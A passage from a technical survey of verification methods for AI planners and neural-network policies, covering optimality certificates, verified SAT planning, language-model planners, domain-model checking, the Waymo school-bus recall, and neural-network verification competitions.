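To avoid writing these invariants by hand, Dold and colleagues modified the search algorithm A* to produce them. For each state, A* adds the cost of reaching it to a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. It continues from the state with the lowest sum and stops when that state is a goal. If the heuristic never overestimates, no plan can cost less than the one found, because every state still to be explored has a sum at least as high as that plan's cost.

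The modified algorithm records this reasoning as it searches. For each state it has explored, it writes a constraint that describes the state and the cost of reaching it. For each state still waiting, the heuristic supplies a small invariant proving that no plan through that state can have a lower cost. The final invariant combines all of these. Since the algorithm finds the plan's cost only at the end, it uses placeholders for it until then.

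The checker does not rely on A* or the heuristic being correct. If a bug made the planner report a suboptimal plan as optimal, no valid proof of optimality could exist, and the checker would reject the certificate.

Dold and colleagues show by counting steps that recording the proof multiplies the running time of A* by at most a constant factor, provided that recording the heuristic's part also slows the heuristic by at most a constant factor. Pattern databases, which store exact distances to the goal in a simplified version of the task, meet this condition. The result is theoretical, and a constant factor can still be large in practice. The certificate also grows with the search, so an exponentially long search produces an exponentially long certificate. Dold and colleagues expect their format to suit many other optimal planners, but this is still a conjecture.

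#### Temporal problems

Unsolvability is harder to certify when a planning problem involves time. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, use the example of someone who has to mend three fuses in a dark cellar by the light of a single match. The match burns for 5 seconds and each repair takes 2 seconds. With only one hand free, the person has to make the repairs one after another, which takes 6 seconds, so there is no plan.

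Rewriting existing temporal planners to produce certificates would be a lot of work, so Wang and Abdulaziz translate the problem into timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. An unverified model checker searches these automata and produces a certificate that they cannot reach the goal. A separate checker, which other researchers had already verified in Isabelle/HOL, checks the certificate.

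The translation is the weak point, since a correct certificate about the wrong automata would be worthless. Even the cellar example needs 27 clock constraints just to stop repairs from starting or ending at the wrong moments. Wang and Abdulaziz therefore proved the translation correct in Isabelle/HOL as well. The translation deliberately tests some numerical conditions only at the start and end of an action instead of throughout, so the automata may allow some invalid plans, but they never exclude a valid one. If the automata cannot reach the goal, the planning problem therefore has no solution, but reaching the goal does not prove that it has one.

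### Proving the planner itself correct

Certificates require a separate check for each answer. The alternative is to verify the planner once, to show that all its answers are correct. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2021) does this for the central part of a planner that translates planning problems into logic.

Such a planner picks a maximum number of steps, called the horizon, and builds a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a plan within the horizon exists. The formula's variables stand for facts such as "the robot is in C after step 2" and "the robot moves from A to C in step 2". A general-purpose program called a SAT solver looks for values that make the formula true, and the planner reads the plan off these values. If no such values exist, the planner tries a longer horizon. For the delivery robot without its battery, the three-step formula is unsatisfiable,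 and the four-step formula yields the plan.

Abdulaziz and Kurz proved in Isabelle/HOL that their translation of planning problems into formulas is sound and complete. Every plan the program extracts from a solution is valid, and the formula has a solution if a plan exists within the horizon.

They then used their program to test Madagascar, a well-established planner of the same type. In at least 24 instances from two domains, Madagascar produced an unsatisfiable formula although a plan within the horizon existed. A validator could not have found this bug, because an unsatisfiable formula yields no plan to validate. Madagascar might still find a plan at a longer horizon, but its result for the shorter horizon, that no plan exists, would be false.

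The verified program is about ten times slower than Madagascar at producing formulas. It also holds the whole formula in memory and often exceeded the experiment's 4-gigabyte limit. In the Transport domain, the SAT solver found solutions for 78 of Madagascar's formulas and only 2 of the verified program's. But when the verified program finished, the solver needed much less time for its formulas than for Madagascar's. Verifying the program's 1,200 lines of code took about 17,500 lines of proof.

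A complete planner also needs a SAT solver and an upper limit on the horizons it must try. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so a task with 12 reachable states has a plan of at most 11 actions or none. Another group had already verified a SAT solver, and Abdulaziz, Norrish and Gretton had verified algorithms for calculating such limits. Abdulaziz and Kurz therefore regard their translation as the last missing component of an executable verified planner. This planner would still take its input from an unverified tool that converts PDDL into a simpler format.

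### Language models as planners

A language model can also serve as a planner, taking the PDDL files as text and writing a plan, but nothing in its design ensures that the plan is valid. Several influential studies from 2023 onwards found that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks. Those results were accurate for the models of the time but no longer describe the strongest models.

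In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) tested seven models on 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Many were large. The Blocksworld tasks, which involve rearranging stacks of blocks, had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in an earlier test set for language models. The prompt contained the domain and problem files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. A task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan.

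For comparison, they ran three classical planners for up to 30 minutes per task. Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had each won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is a common baseline. Corrêa and colleagues also repeated the experiment with every name in the PDDL files replaced by a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it deprives a language model of hints from words like "truck" and "drive". The numbers of solved tasks were as follows:

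| Planner or model | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's models went from solving no tasks with GPT-3.5 to solving 205 with GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any single classical planner. Some of the plans were very long, including a valid 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 produced for an elevator problem, which a single wrong step could have made invalid.

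Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is small, and with one attempt per task we cannot tell how much the totals would vary between runs. The results also differ greatly between domains. In Spanner, where an agent collects spanners to tighten nuts, Gemini solved all 45 tasks and the best classical planner solved 38. In Rovers, where vehicles collect samples and take pictures, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. The three classical planners have different strengths, so together they would have solved at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini did.

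The classical planners also used far less computing power. They ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically solved tasks within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory.

The models may remember these well-known domains from their training data, but this does not seem to explain the result. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a domain even with random names, for example because the structure of the actions matched the puzzle game Sokoban. It did this consistently in four domains and never in the other four. In each group of four, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks with random names than with the original ones.

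Newer papers do not always test newer models. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) calls language models unreliable at planning, citing a figure for "frontier models" from a 2023 paper. Its own experiment used Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, and limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. By comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro could use up to 65,536 tokens for its reasoning and sometimes reached that limit.

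Qwen solved 67.5% of 40 small Blocksworld tasks with the original names and 40% with all names replaced. The tasks were otherwise identical, so this is a careful test of how much names matter to Qwen, but it does not contradict the results for Gemini. Qwen lost about 41% of its successes, as did DeepSeek-R1 in the larger experiment. GPT-5 lost 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6%, so the effect appears to be much weaker in stronger models.

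If we discard every plan that VAL rejects, a language model and VAL together form a sound planner, because every remaining plan is valid in the planning model. The combination is not complete, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures on 115 tasks are no evidence that those tasks have no plan. Asking again may help, but no number of attempts guarantees success. A classical planner with a complete search algorithm will find a plan if one exists, given unlimited time and memory. In practice both are limited, and Scorpion Maidu failed on 126 tasks within its limits.

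Validation does not make the plans optimal either. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks from scratch, which is valid but can waste many moves. The experiment accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans. A lower-bound certificate could prove that a language model's plan is optimal, since the bound does not depend on how the plan was found. But another program would have to produce the certificate, and if it used A*, it would normally find an optimal plan itself.

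## Checking the domain model and the requirements

A plan validator takes the domain model as given, so it accepts any plan that the model wrongly allows. Suppose that in the model, every move by the delivery robot uses 4 units of charge. That is correct on a level floor, but the corridor from C to B has a ramp and takes 7. The validator still accepts the four-step plan. The robot leaves A with 10 units, reaches C with 6, and runs out of charge on the ramp with the sample in its gripper.

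To repair the model, an engineer can give each corridor its own cost:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (door ?from ?to)
                     (>= (battery) (cost ?from ?to)))
  :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))
               (decrease (battery) (cost ?from ?to))))
```

If the problem file lists energy use of 4 and 7 units, no plan exists, because the trip needs 11 units and the battery holds 10. The laboratory then knows in advance that it needs a larger battery or a charger in room C.

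Finding the error is harder than repairing it. The original files contain no information about a ramp, so analysing them alone cannot reveal the error. Someone has to drive the robot along each corridor and compare the charge it uses with the charge given in the model. Other modelling errors are visible in the files, and automatic methods can find some of them.

### Safety properties and the planner's goal

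An engineer can translate the domain model into a model checker's language and check whether it allows a forbidden state, such as a negative battery charge. Such checks usually don't specify the planner's goal, so the checker looks for any sequence of actions that reaches such a state. Shrinah and Eder argue that it may then return sequences that no sound planner would return as a plan. In the original model, every move uses 4 units of charge. Suppose the robot must not be in room C without the sample. The checker finds a violation in which the robot moves to C without it. But going back for the sample would leave only 2 units, too few to deliver it, so no plan for the delivery starts this way.

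A designer who took this counterexample seriously might require the robot to hold the sample before every move. That would remove the counterexample, but it would also prevent the robot from returning from B to fetch another sample.

Shrinah and Eder found a similar case in published work by Smith and colleagues, who had used SPIN to check a planning model for a science mission. The planner's goal was to schedule five activities that produce data, and the property was that every plan schedules all five. The buffer could hold four blocks of data. SPIN returned a schedule that placed the two buffer-emptying activities first, when there was nothing to remove. The buffer was then full after four data-producing activities, and the fifth never took place. This schedule violates the property, but it also misses the goal, so a sound planner would reject it. That objection applies only to planners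 that must achieve the whole goal. Some spacecraft planners drop less important goals when resources run short, and the counterexample could be a useful warning for one of those.

Shrinah and Eder therefore propose goal-constrained verification. They count a sequence of actions as a valid counterexample only if it violates the safety property, achieves the goal from the given initial state, and contains no shorter sequence that also achieves the goal.

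To find such sequences with a model checker, they first confirm that the goal is achievable, because otherwise the check would succeed trivially. If p is the condition that should hold in every state and g is the goal, they then check the property

¬(◇¬p ∧ ◇g).

A run violates this formula if it breaks p and reaches g, in any order. Every transition is also blocked once g is true, because otherwise the checker could return a run in which the robot delivers the sample properly and breaks the rule only after the plan would have ended.

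The delivery robot's empty-handed trip to C is no longer a counterexample. The formula still allows a six-step plan in which the robot puts the sample down in C, picks it up again and continues to B. Two of those steps are unnecessary, so this plan fails the third condition. But some sound planners return plans with unnecessary steps, and with such a planner the robot could end up in C empty-handed. Shrinah and Eder limit their method to planners that never return such plans.

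An engineer can also use a planner to check a safety property. PDDL can express conditions on the whole course of a plan, so the engineer can request a plan that achieves the goal but violates the property. If a complete planner determines that no such plan exists, every plan that achieves that goal satisfies the property.

Each check is limited to one initial state and one goal. Shrinah and Eder argue that the existing methods are not general either, because they also need a specific initial state and a fixed set of objects. The restriction still matters for a robot that replans, because whenever a step fails, its executive requests a plan from a new initial state that the earlier check does not cover.

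### Comparing two domain models

An organisation that trusts one domain model may want to know whether another can replace it. The new model may come from a program that learns models from example plans, or from an engineer who rewrote the old one to speed up planning. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) presents a tool of the same name for proving that two domain models are functionally equivalent, which means that they can be used to solve the same problems for any set of objects, even if the plans differ.

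D-VAL does not handle numbers, so this example leaves out the delivery robot's battery. An engineer renames the model's predicates and adds an action "fetch", which picks up the sample and moves to the next room in one step. D-VAL first removes redundant actions. For each action, it uses a planner to search for a sequence of other actions with the same effects. It discards "fetch" because "pick up" followed by "move" has the same effects. A constraint solver then looks for a one-to-one matching between the predicates of the original and modified models that makes the remaining actions agree. If it finds one, the models are equivalent.

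Shrinah and colleagues tested D-VAL on 75 comparisons built from 13 planning-competition domains. It proved equivalence in under 43 seconds for every domain. Its running time depends only on the size of the domain models. An earlier method compared graphs of reachable states, which had to be done separately for each problem and took longer as problems grew.

If no two actions in a model have the same effects, D-VAL finds a matching whenever one exists, so a failed search proves that the models differ. For other models, a failed search is inconclusive. The two models must also have the same number of atoms, the basic facts used to describe states. This excludes some common ways of rewriting a model, such as splitting a large action into several small ones.

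Equivalent models can all be wrong. If the original allows the gripper to hold two samples at once, so does every equivalent copy. Equivalent models can also differ in whether their plans satisfy a safety rule. Suppose the engineer adds an action that takes the robot from A to B in one step. In the model, a plan that uses this action never visits C, so it satisfies the rule "never enter C", even though the real robot drives through C.

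### Checking time in models and plans

Many spacecraft planners, including Remote Agent's, describe a domain with timelines. Each component, such as the camera or the engine, has a timeline that shows what it is doing at every moment. Rules set how long each activity can last and what other components must be doing meanwhile. For example, taking a picture might require 5 to 10 seconds, with the spacecraft pointed at the target throughout.

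Engineers can check whether every activity is possible by translating these rules into timed automata, the finite-state machines with clocks that Wang and Abdulaziz used for unsolvable problems. If the camera can start warming up only when the spacecraft points at the target, needs 15 seconds to warm up, and must finish its picture within 10 seconds of the start of pointing, no plan can include a picture. This check reveals contradictory durations, but it can miss a wrong duration, such as the turning time that Remote Agent's testers assumed, if that duration is consistent with the other rules.

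Durations also vary between runs, so engineers test how far a plan's timing can shift before the plan fails. Suppose the door between C and B opens 30 seconds into the plan and closes at 55 seconds. The robot is scheduled to start its 20-second drive through the door at 32 seconds and finish at 52, with 3 seconds to spare. A test program can make a thousand copies of the plan, shift the start of the drive in each by a small random amount, and validate them all. If every delay between 0 and 5 seconds is equally likely, about 60% of the copies pass.

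This percentage is an estimate that depends on the assumed delays. A short calculation shows that the plan is guaranteed to remain valid for any delay of up to 3 seconds. An engineer could also make a late arrival in C harmless by changing the plan so that the executive opens the door only when the robot is ready to drive through it.

Robustness tests cover only the range of variation the tester chooses. The battery plan works as long as the second move uses no more than 6 units. If a tester varied the modelled battery use of each move by 25% in either direction, each move would use 3 to 5 units and every copy would pass. Crossing the ramp uses 75% more than the model assumes, so this test would miss the problem.

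### Models written by language models

Writing PDDL takes training, so researchers have tried using language models to translate ordinary task descriptions into PDDL, which a classical planner then uses to search for a plan. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models with Planner-in-the-Loop* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 1,000 tasks from 13 domains. The language models received the domain file and wrote only the problem file. The study measured how many files parsed as well-formed PDDL and how many of those led the planner Fast Downward to a plan.

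| Model | Version | Files that parsed | Parsed files that yielded a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | original | 76.3% | 9.7% |
| | fine-tuned | 85.7% | 80.1% |
| | fine-tuned, with repair | 84.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | original | 84.6% | 32.4% |
| | fine-tuned | 88.7% | 54.6% |
| | fine-tuned, with repair | 90.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | original | 69.9% | 37.5% |
| | fine-tuned | 66.9% | 29.7% |
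| | fine-tuned, with repair | 79.0% | 37.6% |

Over three-quarters of the original Llama model's files parsed, but fewer than a tenth of those yielded a plan, so parsing is little evidence that a file is usable for planning. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, greatly improved Llama's results but worsened those of GPT-OSS. All of these models are small, so little can be inferred from the percentages about the strongest models of 2026.

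A file that yields a plan can still describe the wrong task. Suppose someone asks for the sample to be taken to room B, and the language model writes this goal:

```
(:goal (robot-at b))
```

The file parses, and the planner returns "move A to C, move C to B". The validator accepts this plan, and the robot arrives in B without the sample.

The repair procedure can make such errors harder to notice. If a file fails to parse or yields no plan, the language model receives the error messages and edits the file, up to five times, stopping as soon as a plan exists. Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery problem in which the language model left out a connection between two places. Adding the connection was the right repair, because all the tasks in their test had a plan. In a real building, there may be no plan because there is no door. The language model could then add a door that does not exist,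 and the planner would send the robot into a wall.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the generated files with reference files. For the repaired Llama version, the average overlap in facts was 82.8%. They report that 81.2% of its files led to the same outcome as the reference, with a similar plan. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If 84.9% of the files parsed and 80.7% of those yielded a plan, only about 69% of all files yielded one. The measure also counts two failures as agreement, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers had chosen test tasks that a planner could solve.

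The task descriptions were also easier than ordinary requests. A program generated them from the reference files, using fixed templates that listed the objects, the initial facts and the goal. A person asking for a delivery would probably not mention which doors connect which rooms.

If a language model also writes the domain file, one wrong effect can cause errors in every problem that uses the file. D-VAL could compare the file with a trusted domain model, but people often use a language model because they have no trusted domain model. They can still test the file on small tasks whose answers they know. Some of these tasks should be unsolvable, because a domain model that allows too much will still produce a plan for every solvable task.

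### The Waymo school-bus recall

A system can fail because its requirements are wrong, because its model of the world is wrong, or because its code does not do what the designers specified. A goal that doesn't mention keeping the sample upright is an error in the requirements, the missing ramp is an error in the model, and the Remote Agent daemon's lost wake-up signal was an error in the code. Failures are often harder to classify than these, as a recall by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, shows.

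In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October and estimated in its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that 2,000 vehicles were affected. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had a software fix and would file a recall. Waymo announced a recall in early December. It said its recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

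Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. After a car stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing lights, the software sometimes determined that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out.

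These features caused the problem only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and the recall covered 3,067 units of the software. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, so crash statistics would not have revealed the fault.

The filing best supports the explanation that the requirements contained an error. The car was supposed to keep out of a bus's way and also to remain stopped while the bus's lights flashed, and the software prioritized the first requirement over the second. Waymo says the remedy corrects this priority and includes other, unspecified improvements.

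The model probably also contained an error. After the August release, the software sometimes inferred that the car was in the way of a priority vehicle. A bus that has stopped to let children on or off is not trying to drive away, so if the bus was the priority vehicle, the inference was presumably wrong. In that case, a bad prediction about the bus triggered the behaviour, which an incorrect priority then allowed.

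The filing contains no evidence of an error in the code but does not rule one out. Waymo's programmers may have failed to implement a priority that its designers specified correctly. Waymo has not published its internal requirements, and it left the form's separate field for the cause blank.

The case also suggests that dismissing counterexamples as unreachable is risky. Suppose a team had model-checked the rule that a car stopped for a school bus stays stopped until the bus's lights go off. The checker could have returned a run in which the software concludes that the car is in the way and the car drives on. Before August 2025 the team might have dismissed this run because the predictions never led to that conclusion in practice. The new release made the run possible without changing the features themselves. Engineers therefore have to reconsider such judgements whenever another component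 changes.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Incidents may still have occurred, because a citation requires someone to report or record the violation. The first known event in Waymo's recall filing did not lead to a citation.

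NHTSA did not find in its query that the fix had failed. It kept the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query came about 50 weeks later. Even if the fix had halved weekly incidents, almost three-quarters of them would have happened after it, ignoring school holidays and changes in fleet size. NHTSA's statement does show that cars continued to pass school buses after the fix.

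Some of the later incidents may have had a different cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus, and its software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

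The assistant's answer was wrong, and the software may have handled it as its designers intended. If so, the requirement is questionable, because it allowed one wrong answer to send the car past a bus that was picking up children. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its report in March 2026.

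## Proving properties of neural-network policies

A neural-network policy consists of numbers, called parameters, that a training program adjusted until the policy performed well. Usually no single parameter represents a door or a battery, so an engineer cannot review the policy line by line as they could a domain model. Verifiers instead treat the network as a mathematical function and try to prove statements about its outputs.

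Such a statement can concern one decision or a whole run. A verifier can check a statement about one decision, such as "if the scanner reports an obstacle within half a metre, the policy does not choose to go forward", from the network alone. A statement about a whole run, such as "the robot never hits anything", also depends on how the robot moves and what its sensors report next. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call the two kinds of check step-wise and multi-step verification. They cover policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and they consider the step-wise tools more mature.

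### Claims about one decision

A step-wise problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The network violates the property if f(x) lies in Y for at least one x in X. Since X usually contains far too many inputs to try, many verifiers compute R, an over-approximation of the set of outputs that the network can produce from X. They then compare R with Y:

- If R and Y do not overlap, the property is proved.
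- If R lies wholly inside Y, the property is violated, and every input in X is a counterexample.
- If R lies partly inside Y, the check is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs in the overlap.

Under Marzari and colleagues' formal definition of this method, a policy violates the property exactly when R lies inside Y. This is too narrow, because a policy that chooses wrongly for one input in a million is also unsafe, even though R would lie mostly outside Y.

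Suppose the delivery robot has a tiny policy with one sensor reading x as its input. It calculates two scores and takes the action with the higher one:

forward = ReLU(2x − 1)
turn = ReLU(2x − 0.5)

ReLU, the most common building block of these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The requirement is that "turn" must win for every reading from 0.4 to 0.9. Interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest value of each score separately:

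| Readings | Forward score | Turn score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 1.3 | inconclusive |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | turn wins |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 1.1 | turn wins |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.1 to 1.3 | turn wins |

When computed over the whole range, the two intervals overlap. They allow a forward score of 0.8 together with a turn score of 0.3, which would require x to be both 0.9 and 0.4. Splitting the range at 0.6 and 0.8 removes the overlap and proves the property. A single split would not be enough, because the lower part would have to end below 0.65 and the upper part would have to start above it.

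With one input, splitting is cheap. A policy with ten inputs, each split into three parts, already needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 checks.

### Constraint solving, and why the problem is hard

A verifier can also search directly for a violating input. Each ReLU is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its input. Once the verifier fixes which ReLUs are on, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can decide whether a violation is possible.

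In the example, the ReLU in the turn score is on for all readings from 0.4 to 0.9. The one in the forward score gives two cases:

- **Off (x ≤ 0.5).** A violation needs 0 ≥ 2x − 0.5, so x would have to be at most 0.25, which is outside the range.
- **On (x ≥ 0.5).** A violation needs 2x − 1 ≥ 2x − 0.5, which is false for every x.

Neither case allows a violation, so the property holds. A solution in either case would have been a counterexample for the engineers to examine. Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) and its successor Marabou are solvers of this type. They delay splitting into cases as long as possible, because a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off.

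No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. One proof translates logical formulas into networks. For example, the condition "a or not b or c", where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true), fails only if a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others, so adding up one such neuron per condition gives 0 exactly when every condition holds.

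The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the encoding has to exclude. It does this with the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1), which on the interval from 0 to 1 is zero only at the endpoints. A verifier that can decide whether some input makes both kinds of sum zero can therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

Researchers use such networks to test verifiers because the correct answers are known in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 of these networks, half built from satisfiable formulas and half from unsatisfiable ones.

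### Bound propagation with branching

Interval bounds are loose because they ignore the fact that both scores depend on the same x. Linear bound propagation keeps track of this by enclosing each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines. In the forward score, the ReLU's input z = 2x − 1 ranges from −0.2 to 0.8. Over that range, the line 0.8z + 0.16 never lies below the ReLU. Therefore

forward ≤ 0.8(2x − 1) + 0.16 = 1.6x − 0.64

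and, since turn = 2x − 0.5 here,

turn − forward ≥ 0.4x + 0.14.

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.3, at x = 0.4, so "turn" always wins by at least 0.3. The verifier has proved this without splitting anything.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines such bounds with branching. The α part adjusts the lines by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. If the result is still inconclusive, the program splits the problem, for example into one case with a certain ReLU on and another with it off. The β part adds each case's conditions to the bound calculation. Graphics processors can work on many cases at once. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its bounds to an exact solver.

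A counterexample shows that a policy fails somewhere, but engineers retraining it may need to know the size of the unsafe region. Finding that region exactly is harder still. Marzari and colleagues report a comparison on a collision-avoidance policy in which an exact method took 6,352 seconds. The approximate method PREMAP covered 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds without including any safe inputs. A sampling-based method covered about as much in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

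### From ACAS Xu to VNN-COMP 2026

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks for it, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers about the two aircraft, scores five possible turn advisories, and recommends the one with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues specified ten properties for the networks. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

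In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per check, and three tools completed all 186 checks. Faster hardware probably accounts for part of the improvement. The three tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. A counterexample here is one piece of advice that breaks a stated rule, which may or may not lead to a collision.

The competition is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 8 participating teams, and 11 submitted tools in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94%. That figure is flattering, because almost a third of the checks came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. Its results varied a lot between benchmarks:

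| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

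A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network was easy to check, though some of its 18 properties let only a single pixel change. The transformers are nearly two thousand times smaller, yet more than a third of their checks remained unsolved. Transformers use operations that are much harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

How a network is trained also makes a difference. In another benchmark, the researchers trained image classifiers to make robustness easier to prove, and then selected many hard cases. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 cases in this benchmark.

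### When a reported proof is wrong

Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers. This may be a real achievement, but the competition could hardly have detected an error because the benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find a counterexample. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a proof and reject one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which samples a network's outputs instead of computing bounds guaranteed to contain them, scored full marks on two benchmarks, although its developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound. A competition score is therefore evidence that a tool's answers are right, which is weaker than evidence that its proofs are valid.

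Checking verifiers' answers will matter more as language models write verification software. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on a language model. Vibecheck came second in the competition, solved 3,108 checks and gave no answer that the organisers judged incorrect. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as the planners that issue certificates of optimality do.

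A correct proof about a network may not hold for the program that runs it, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while computers round. For example, a network that calculates ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 should output 1 when x = 1. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it outputs 0, because 16,777,217 has no 32-bit floating-point representation and is rounded to 16,777,216. The program therefore violates the property that the output is at least 0.5 when x = 1, even though that property can be proved in exact arithmetic.

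Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but rounding can still change results close to a boundary. The organisers therefore tightened their rules for 2026. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If its output misses the unsafe set by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers do not use it against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot settle every borderline case, because their reference calculation also rounds. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

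### Why safe steps can add up to an unsafe run

Suppose the delivery robot drives along a corridor with an open stairwell 1.5 m to the left of its planned line. A verifier has proved that sensor noise can never push the robot more than 0.1 m sideways in any one step. But if the noise pushes it 0.1 m to the left at every step, the robot reaches the stairwell after 15 steps.

A policy's actions also affect its later inputs. Once the robot has drifted, its camera captures the corridor from a different angle, and those images may fall outside the set of inputs the proof covers. To prove anything about a whole run, a verifier needs a model of how the robot and its surroundings respond to each action.

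### Closed-loop reachability

Let g(x, a) be the next state when the robot takes action a in state x. Closed-loop reachability starts from a set R₀ of possible initial states and repeatedly computes a set that contains all possible next states:

Rₖ₊₁ ⊇ { g(x, f(x)) : x ∈ Rₖ }

If none of the sets R₀ to R_N touches an unsafe state, the robot is safe for N steps.

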